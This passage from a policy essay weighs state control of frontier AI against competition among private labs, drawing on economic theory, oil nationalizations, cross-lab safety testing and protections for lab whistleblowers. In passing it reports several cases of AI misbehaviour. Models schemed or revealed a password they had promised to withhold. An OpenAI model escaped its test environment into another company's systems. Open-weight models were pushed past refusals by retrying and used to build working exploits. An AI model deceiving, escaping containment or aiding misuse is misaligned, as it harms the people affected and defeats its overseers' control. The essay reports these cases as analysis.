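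A single state project would remove this restraint almost completely. Galbraith noted that car and oil companies had escaped countervailing power by controlling distribution all the way to the consumer, which left no strong retailer in between. If the government both built the models and was their main military user, it would be both seller and buyer, so there would be no bargain in which either side could object.

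Countervailing power also fails when demand is very strong, because a seller that loses a large customer can find another. If demand for frontier AI exceeded the computing power available to serve it, customers would have little power over the labs. The labs would find it easier to refuse the Pentagon, since they could sell the same capacity elsewhere.

The harder problem is that Galbraith was explaining prices and wages. Strong buyers resist a strong seller because they want some of its profits, and that motive gives them no reason to protect third parties. Galbraith described homebuilders who allied with unions and local politicians to keep prices and wages up at the house buyer's expense. A lab and a defense department could likewise bargain hard over the price of a surveillance system and still agree on its use.

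### Private power as a danger of its own

The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson attacked Friedman's inference from competition to freedom. Friedman began with households that could produce everything they needed. Such a household trades only if it gains by trading, so nobody coerces anybody. Friedman extended this conclusion to a modern economy on the condition that people are free to decline any particular exchange. He argued that other sellers protect consumers from coercion by one seller, and other employers do the same for workers.

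Macpherson replied in 1968 that this was the wrong condition. The households in the simple model were free because they could decline to trade at all. Workers with no capital of their own can turn down one employer but not all of them, so their choice is not fully voluntary.

The point applies to AI with little change. If employers, banks and public offices come to rely on frontier models, someone may be able to choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not to avoid all three. Having several private labs protects that person from the whims of any one lab, but not from terms that every lab imposes. If the labs held means of force, the choice would be worse, closer to choosing which armed protector to pay. But Macpherson's criticism doesn't show that a single state owner would be better, since people couldn't refuse that owner either.

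Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, made a different complaint in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, businesses make many of the decisions on which jobs, investment and growth depend. Governments can forbid companies to do things but can't easily order them to invest, so they have to offer inducements. Officials who want to be reelected therefore pay close attention to what business needs, often before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business, and concluded that the large corporation did not fit into democratic theory.

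On Lindblom's account, private wealth influences the state as well as restraining it, and that influence may be stronger when the state badly needs what a company has. A government that depends on a lab for its defenses will hesitate to prosecute it or cut its contracts. Having several labs should help, because officials can punish one and buy from another. It won't help much if the labs all want the same thing, such as weaker regulation, because the government can't risk offending all of them at once.

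### Who should control force

Some theorists of open societies reject private force altogether. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), the economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast tried to explain how societies keep people from fighting. In what they call a natural state, which they think describes most of recorded history, power is divided among elites who could each use violence. The elites keep the peace because each has privileges, such as a trading monopoly, that a war would destroy. Protecting those privileges means stopping other people from forming competing organizations.

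An open access order, their name for societies such as the modern United States, lets almost anyone start a company, a party or a newspaper. They set three conditions for reaching it: a rule of law that binds elites, organizations that outlive their founders, and consolidated political control of the armed forces. If private groups kept their own means of violence, peace would again depend on buying them off.

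This is the most serious theoretical challenge to private plurality. Several labs that each held decisive capability would be much like the elites of a natural state. They might restrain each other and the government, but only by being dangerous, and adding more labs would add more dangerous parties. Everyone else would have to live with whatever bargain they reached.

North, Wallis and Weingast's theory doesn't favor an unrestricted takeover either. By consolidated control of force, they mean control by a political system that independent organizations can contest, and they argue that open economic competition and open political competition sustain each other. A president who commanded the army and owned the only source of frontier AI would have consolidated control of force but weakened the organizations that are supposed to keep that control accountable.

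A lab is difficult to place because it is both a company and a private force. An open society needs many organizations like a company that sells software to hospitals and banks, but it should have no private forces, and a lab holds something that could overpower an army.

The arms industry offers a partial precedent for public control of privately owned AI labs. Private companies build American fighter aircraft, and the government decides who may buy them and when to use them, so public control of force has never required public ownership of the factories. But an aircraft company has no squadrons to fly its planes into battle, whereas a lab that holds the weights of its best model can run the model itself, at least if it has the computers. The comparison becomes less reassuring as AI gets closer to being usable as a weapon without pilots, bases or anyone else's cooperation. The government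 would then have to control who may run the strongest models and for what purposes, even if private shareholders still owned the lab.

### What happened when states took over oil

These are mostly arguments from principle, and critics have long complained about that. Tilman, in *Ideology and Utopia in Milton Friedman*, saw little evidence that a free market causes political freedom in countries like the United States. The claim can't be tested on frontier AI, because there is no record of states nationalizing it. Oil is probably the nearest substitute, because it is a single industry of great strategic value that many governments took over from private companies in the twentieth century, with a wave of seizures in the 1970s.

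In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal compared five former Soviet republics rich in oil and gas: Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. The five shared a recent institutional history but chose different owners for their petroleum. Jones Luong and Weinthal argued that ownership structure mattered more to the weakness of institutions in producing countries than oil wealth itself, which political scientists had often blamed. They distinguished ownership from control, since a state can own a field and let foreign companies run it.

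In their account, domestic private owners and the government bargain over taxes. The owners want to know what they will have to pay, and a government that can't just take the money wants a reliable way to collect it, so both gain from clear rules. When the state owns and controls the industry, officials can draw on its income directly, and neither they nor the managers have much reason to want rules that would limit them. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which kept their industries under state control, fitted this pessimistic prediction. Russia, which had privatized much of its oil in the 1990s, fitted the prediction for private ownership when it substantially reformed its tax system in the early 2000s.

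In October 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and at the end of 2004 the state oil company Rosneft acquired Yukos's main production business. Private owners had been strong enough to bargain for better tax rules, but they couldn't stop a president who had decided to use prosecutors and tax claims against one of them. Russia had several other oil companies, but they did not save Yukos. Private ownership had given the government a reason to make rules, but owners still needed courts that the government did not control to protect them.

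In *Power Grab* (2020), Paasha Mahdavi uses cross-national statistics and case studies to argue that leaders nationalize oil and mineral companies to stay in office, and that it tends to work. A takeover gives the ruler better information about the industry's revenue and a larger share of it, which can pay for supporters and security forces. The finding fits the fear that state control of a strategic industry entrenches whoever runs the state, but cause and effect are hard to separate. Rulers choose when to nationalize, and a high oil price can both encourage them to do it and keep them in power afterward.

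Frontier AI differs from oil in ways that could make state control of it either more or less dangerous. A ruler with oil money must still pay soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, whereas AI might replace them, so the danger may be greater than it has been with oil. But a government that seizes an oil field keeps the oil, while a lab's researchers can resign and its models soon fall behind if nobody improves them, so a government that seized a lab might gain much less than it expected.

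The companies that lost their oil were also often foreign, so expelling them could remove an outside power from a country's politics without removing a domestic check. That makes those cases a poor match for an American president taking over American labs. Many of the governments that nationalized also already had few working checks. Norway, by contrast, had strong courts, a free press and regular changes of government before the oil money came, and it kept them and remained a stable democracy after setting up a state oil company in 1972.

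## What competing labs do to restrain one another

The usual case for having several AI labs is that competition restrains them in four ways. Rivals have the skill and the motive to expose a lab's malpractice. Customers who distrust one lab can switch to another. Each lab has to sell its best systems to keep up, which spreads powerful AI among many users. And no lab can easily build a lead so large that nobody could counter it. One of these effects can fail while the others hold, because each depends on different conditions. For example, rivals need access to a lab's models to expose malpractice, while customers need a good substitute before they can switch. If the government attacks a lab, however, its rivals might be no more help than Russia's other oil companies were to Yukos.

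### Exposing a rival's malpractice

Finding out whether a frontier model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon takes specialists, test software and a lot of computing power. Rival labs already have these because they test their own models. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be harder to plant in a model when several independent groups have the expertise to find them.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of hard factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused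 less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming (roughly, deceiving people to pursue a hidden goal), o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, and Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on. In one password test, Opus 4 recognized that the user was trying to trick it and explained that it would not reveal the password, but then revealed it anyway.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models. But according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to cooperate with misuse, such as requests for detailed drug-making instructions.

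OpenAI and Anthropic each published real weaknesses in the other's products, which few companies would let a competitor do. OpenAI doesn't seem to have learned much, though. It wrote that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities, and it had already released GPT-5, which it said did better on several of the same problems.

The exercise also covered only what each lab chose to open up. OpenAI tested Anthropic's released models through the ordinary developer interface, with some outer safeguards relaxed. It could not see Anthropic's training data or unreleased models, where an inspector would want to look for a secret loyalty. A lab can withdraw even this limited access. SQ Magazine notes that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's use of Claude over terms-of-service violations. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each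 Other's AI* reported that the two had come close to a new agreement, so mutual testing had apparently not become routine.

A lab's staff can criticize a rival without the rival's permission. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a new model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calling this "reckless." Marks also pointed out that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticized the missing report and said that Grok's "companion mode" amplified the worst existing problems with emotional dependence. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities,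 but gave no results.

xAI later published a risk framework and its first model card. The framework's rule on misalignment let the company deploy a model as long as it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. Rivals may have helped to shame xAI into publishing something, although it had also promised such disclosures at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They didn't shame it into lasting improvement.

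Rivalry gives critics at competing labs a motive to speak up, but it also makes them easy to dismiss. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes how rarely lab heads support each other in public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, calls its chief executive "Scam Altman," and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercializing AI too fast. xAI's critics also came from companies with lapses of their own, since OpenAI and Google had both released models before their system cards were ready.

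A lab also has little reason to expose something it does itself, and this weakness matters more to the dispute over state control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. They joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defense partnerships. If every lab had a contract for domestic surveillance, none would gain much by drawing attention to another's.

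### Customers and the spread of capability

Customers need a comparable alternative before they can punish a lab by leaving, and in 2026 most of them have one. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts four substantial sellers of closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the two kinds using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On September 1 the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60 percent as much.

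The developer of an open-weight model can't alter or withdraw a copy that a customer already has. If the government merged every American lab, those copies would still work, though they would gradually fall behind newer models.

Customers mostly care about price and quality. Forethought expects competition to produce safer systems only as far as customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Switching labs is just as useful to a customer who wants fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI after Anthropic's refusal showed.

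A lab that keeps a strong model off the market can also lose customers to its competitors. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in April 2026, but OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 the same month. Britain's AI Security Institute said both models were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. By June, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, the public version of Mythos.

Open-weight developers then spread the same abilities further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. Open-weight models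 released during most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

Releasing model weights is good for people who would otherwise have no access to such tools, but some of those people are criminals. Nobody can recall the weights after release. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October test of GLM-5.3. The model took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

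A single state project could tightly restrict access to a frontier model, but a few officials would then have exclusive use of it. Several closed labs that sell access to their models let more people use them, and each lab can still watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer.

### How close the labs are

Public measurements suggest that no lab had a lead in 2026 that its rivals couldn't close. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. In May it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. The four-point gap between first and last is about half of what OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which it released more than eight months apart.

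Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend a lot on the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and by this method the open-weight lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

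Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at four months, counting an open model as caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score higher. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much larger gap on those with private questions. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests.

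| Measurement | Basis | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

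All these figures leave out models that labs have kept private. Outside testers need access to a model to score it, and a lab can use a new model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. For instance, Epoch's data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and give it no score. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached the published scores earlier with private models.

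If the leading labs all hold models back for about the same time, public rankings still show roughly how close they are. But a lab that holds models back much longer than the others could have a large lead that the rankings don't show. Outsiders also know little about how labs use these models. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written papers with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

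There is good evidence that no lab sells a model far beyond what its rivals can offer, but much weaker evidence about whether any lab has an unreleased one, which matters more for a seizure of power.

### The cost of racing

The competition that makes each lab keep up also puts a lab at a disadvantage if it slows down to be careful. At the pace Raschka measured, if a lab spent an extra three months on safety tests, anyone might be able to download a model as good as its last release by the time it finished. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls racing a risk amplifier, because pressure to release models before testing them properly makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

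The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) described an industry in which "competitive pressures and technological ambition far outpace safety infrastructure and norms." A year later, the institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

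Forethought hopes that competition can also produce a race to the top, in which labs try to look more responsible by publishing safety research and examining each other's systems. The 2025 exercise fits that hope, but the labs' weaker commitments in 2026 don't. Racing may not be the only reason the commitments weakened, since the labs were also seeking military customers.

In February 2026, even Anthropic, which had the institute's best grade, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. One company's good intentions are therefore unlikely to end the race.

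### How competition could fade without a takeover

Labs can also be less independent than they look. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, while Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor with money in two labs has little to gain when one damages the other. Nvidia also supplies chips to most of the industry, so pressure on Nvidia could affect several labs at once. A large shared customer such as the Pentagon could demand the same terms from all of them.

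The labs have also begun to work together on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was planning joint steps with its two main competitors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described their plan for a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Shared tests could catch problems that one lab would miss. But companies that write their own standards may settle on lenient ones, and a lab might hesitate to criticize a rival whose approval it needs.

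Rising costs could reduce the number of labs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, since developers need real revenue to attract more investment. The same is true among the closed labs. If only one earned enough to pay for the next generation of models, it would have no competitors left, even without a government takeover.

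Automated research could have the same result much faster. Suppose AI made a lab's research ten times as fast, and its nearest rival reached the same point three months later. In those three months the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. The rival would still be only three months behind, but by then the leader might have systems that nobody else could resist. The lag in months, which most people report, would become a poor guide to whether one lab could stop another.

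### Slowing a race without merging the labs

A single project could reduce racing between labs, which is one of the better arguments for it, but Forethought points out that regulation could also reduce racing, and that teams inside a single project might still race each other. If regulation required every lab to spend the same time on testing, a careful lab would lose much less ground to its rivals. The labs would keep their separate owners, staff and customers, and could still test and criticize each other's models.

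*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorize several private bodies to certify labs that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified labs would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The rules would apply to companies rather than particular models, so they could cover the internal systems that public rankings miss. The certifying bodies could also pass safety information between labs, since labs that shared it directly might break antitrust law.

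The lab in the greatest hurry could stay out of a voluntary system and accept the legal risk. Certifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient, although Ball includes safeguards against this. Compulsory rules would stop labs from opting out but give the executive some power over every lab. An official who can delay a model because it is unsafe may also be able to delay it because the lab refused the government something else.

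Neither regulating American labs nor merging them would slow Chinese labs. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best public models, regulators can't hold American labs back for much longer than that without giving up the lead, unless China accepts similar limits. A single American project couldn't slow down for much longer than that either.

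## Employees who leave, refuse or blow the whistle

A rival can test only what a lab gives it access to, but the lab's own staff work with its training data and unreleased models. The lab also depends on their work. Employees can therefore restrain a lab by telling others what it is doing or by refusing to take part.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) described two ways to respond when an organization goes wrong. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organization by complaining, petitioning or protesting. Whistleblowing is a form of voice in which an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to stop it, such as a regulator, a legislator or a reporter.

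Hirschman argued that managers listen harder to critics who could leave. But the manager has to believe the employee would actually go. Suppose a researcher objects to a surveillance project and has an offer from another lab at similar pay. The researcher would lose little by leaving and the employer would lose a good deal, so the employer has a reason to negotiate. If the researcher would have to give up AI research, the employer can guess that a threat to leave is a bluff.

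When people can leave easily, complaints can also lose force, because the people who care most tend to leave first. Hirschman concluded that Nigeria's state railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks. A lab can lose its critics in the same way. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic, and OpenAI broke up the team.

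Quitting a lab because it is building something dangerous also doesn't protect the researcher, or anyone else, from the result. This gives conscientious people a reason to stay and argue, but Hirschman thought they often stayed too long. He described officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration, where their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them.

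### What changes when there is one employer

A single project would leave dissenting researchers with no other frontier lab in their country to join. Some researchers already face limits on moving to a rival, but much milder ones. Google DeepMind has reportedly used noncompete agreements to keep some British staff away from rivals for up to a year. California refuses to enforce most such agreements, which helps staff at the labs there.

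A state project would probably also require many of its staff to hold a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information. The executive grants clearances and can withdraw them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny one. A researcher who lost a clearance could not hold any job that required it.

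The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance, citing his character and his associations with communists, although the original charges had also included this opposition. If the government could do this to one of the country's most famous physicists, less prominent scientists had reason to be careful.

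Security clearances normally go only to American citizens, and many researchers at American labs are foreign. Those on the most common work visa generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Finding one may be feasible when several labs are hiring but would be very hard if there were only one lab.

Federal employees can resign, but they can't legally strike. In August 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air-traffic controllers for striking, while supervisors and military controllers kept many planes flying. The ban might not cover a state AI project's researchers, depending on who formally employed them. Many Los Alamos scientists, for example, worked for the University of California, which ran the laboratory for the government.

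### What protest has achieved at private labs

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the work in the spring of 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

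The employees got most of what they had asked Google for, but they didn't stop Maven. Palantir and other companies continued the work, and Maven became one of the Pentagon's main AI systems. Google also became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it fired more soon afterward. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons ban from its principles.

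OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat in November 2023. The board had dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, which made the threat very credible. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

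But the staff had used their power to defeat another check, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose job was to overrule the chief executive if the company's mission required it. The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if Altman had stayed away. Many employees may simply have thought the board had behaved badly, since it explained so little. Because these motives can't be separated now, the episode is weak evidence that staff would force a lab to change course to protect outsiders, though it is good evidence that they can force such a change.

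Equity can also keep people quiet. When the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). After press coverage, OpenAI backed down and released former employees from similar terms. His refusal worked partly because he could afford to lose the money and reporters were free to write about the agreement.

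In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They objected to broad confidentiality agreements. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, they wrote, but many of the dangers that worried the signers were not yet illegal. They asked labs to set up a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously, and not to retaliate against those who went public after other routes had failed. The labs made no joint commitment to do so, but legislators later took up the problem of dangers that break no law.

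Retaliation is hard to prove when a company can give another reason for firing someone. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued xAI in June. He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. These are allegations, but other employees will notice how such disputes end.

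The largest employee statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026), came in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development if necessary, and argues that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the signers on the first day. The total later reached 1,171.

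The statement's signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so calling it a staff revolt would be misleading. They asked the government to act, and they didn't threaten to leave or refuse any work. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. That is probably its clearest achievement. Any effect on policy is hard to separate from the influence of the executives who signed.

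Staff at different labs can also support each other, as some did in February 2026 when they publicly backed Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon. Such support matters more when it comes from employees of companies the government might turn to next.

### What the law protects at private labs

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects some AI employees who report dangers that are not yet illegal. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

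SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a firing, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. The court can also order a temporary remedy before the case ends. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the labor commissioner's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000. The law defines large developers as having more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they have more to fear from an employee's lawsuit than from the fine.

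California's AI law protects staff who report a catastrophic risk only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. It isn't clear whether that covers most people who work on security and safety or just a small team. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behavior, get no such protection. They were removed from the bill by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' complaints that late changes narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards.

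The definition of catastrophic risk is the bigger limitation for the argument about concentrated power. It covers only the danger that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and the incident must involve AI that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, however large. An employee who saw the chief executive preparing to use obedient AI to seize power would therefore have to rely mainly on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking.

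That general protection doesn't help with government misuse that is legal. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. So an engineer who thinks a legal surveillance program is dangerous gets little protection from the act. The engineer would probably get even less if a federal agency owned the lab, because states generally can't regulate federal agencies.

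Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in existing law with an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government, it isn't clear that any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing them.

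Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had endorsed it. But Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee, and only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

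Federal law already gives some protection to lab employees who work on Pentagon contracts. They may report abuse of authority, lawbreaking connected with the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to the public, if they report it to officials, Congress or a responsible manager. The law does not cover work for the intelligence agencies. A Senate bill to expand contractors' protections was on the House's list of business for November 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America.

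### Scientists inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project gave its scientists very little influence over how the government used their work. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most of them didn't know they were building a weapon, so they couldn't object to it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on one, he asked to leave. By Rotblat's later account, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a file that accused Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and Chadwick told Rotblat about it. Rotblat was able to leave, but the intelligence chief insisted that he not tell colleagues why. He told them that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left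 in Poland.

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. His departure had no visible effect on the work, and it couldn't encourage his colleagues to follow because they didn't know the real reason for it. He published his account in 1985, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that campaigning.

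Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in atomic weapons, tried to influence how the bomb was used instead of leaving the Manhattan Project. In July 1945 he circulated a petition at the project's Chicago laboratory asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked Truman to consider the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy people signed the final version.

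The petition had to go through the army, which ran the project. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, on July 19. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it on July 25 to General Leslie Groves, the project's commander. Groves kept it until August 1, then sent it to the office of the secretary of war. Truman was at a conference in Germany, and there is no sign that he saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. The army then used secrecy rules to stop Szilard from publishing it.

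Truman might well have ignored the petition, since some of his advisers considered similar arguments and rejected them. The signers also had little to bargain with, because the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work. But a general who wanted to use the bomb controlled the only approved route to the president, and the signers couldn't lawfully go to the newspapers.

Scientists from the Manhattan Project had more success after the war, when the government had made the bomb's existence public. They lobbied Congress against a bill that they thought would leave atomic energy under military influence. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian commission. So state scientists can influence policy once they can speak openly, although in this case that was too late to affect the first use of the bomb.

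### Secrecy law and official channels

The state can restrict what its former employees publish for the rest of their lives. Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, published *Decent Interval* in 1977, a book about the agency's failures during the fall of Saigon. He had signed an agreement to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication, but he did not submit this book. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made him hand over everything he had earned from it, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

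OpenAI's exit terms look similar to the CIA's review before publication, since both used money to enforce a lifelong promise. But OpenAI gave up its terms soon after reporters described them, while the CIA's review has survived for more than four decades with the Supreme Court's approval. Although the CIA had a more legitimate purpose, because it has secrets that could get people killed and OpenAI was protecting its reputation, a would-be critic can lose about as much under either.

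Disclosing classified information can also lead to prison. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, giving national defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it carries a sentence of up to ten years for each count. Judges have generally not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Taking a private lab's trade secrets can be a crime too, but since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who report a suspected crime by disclosing them confidentially to an official or a lawyer.

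Intelligence staff have an official route to Congress. Under a 1998 law, an employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the government, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later rules prohibit retaliation, including action against the employee's security clearance, but employees have to seek a remedy mostly inside the executive branch and can't normally sue.

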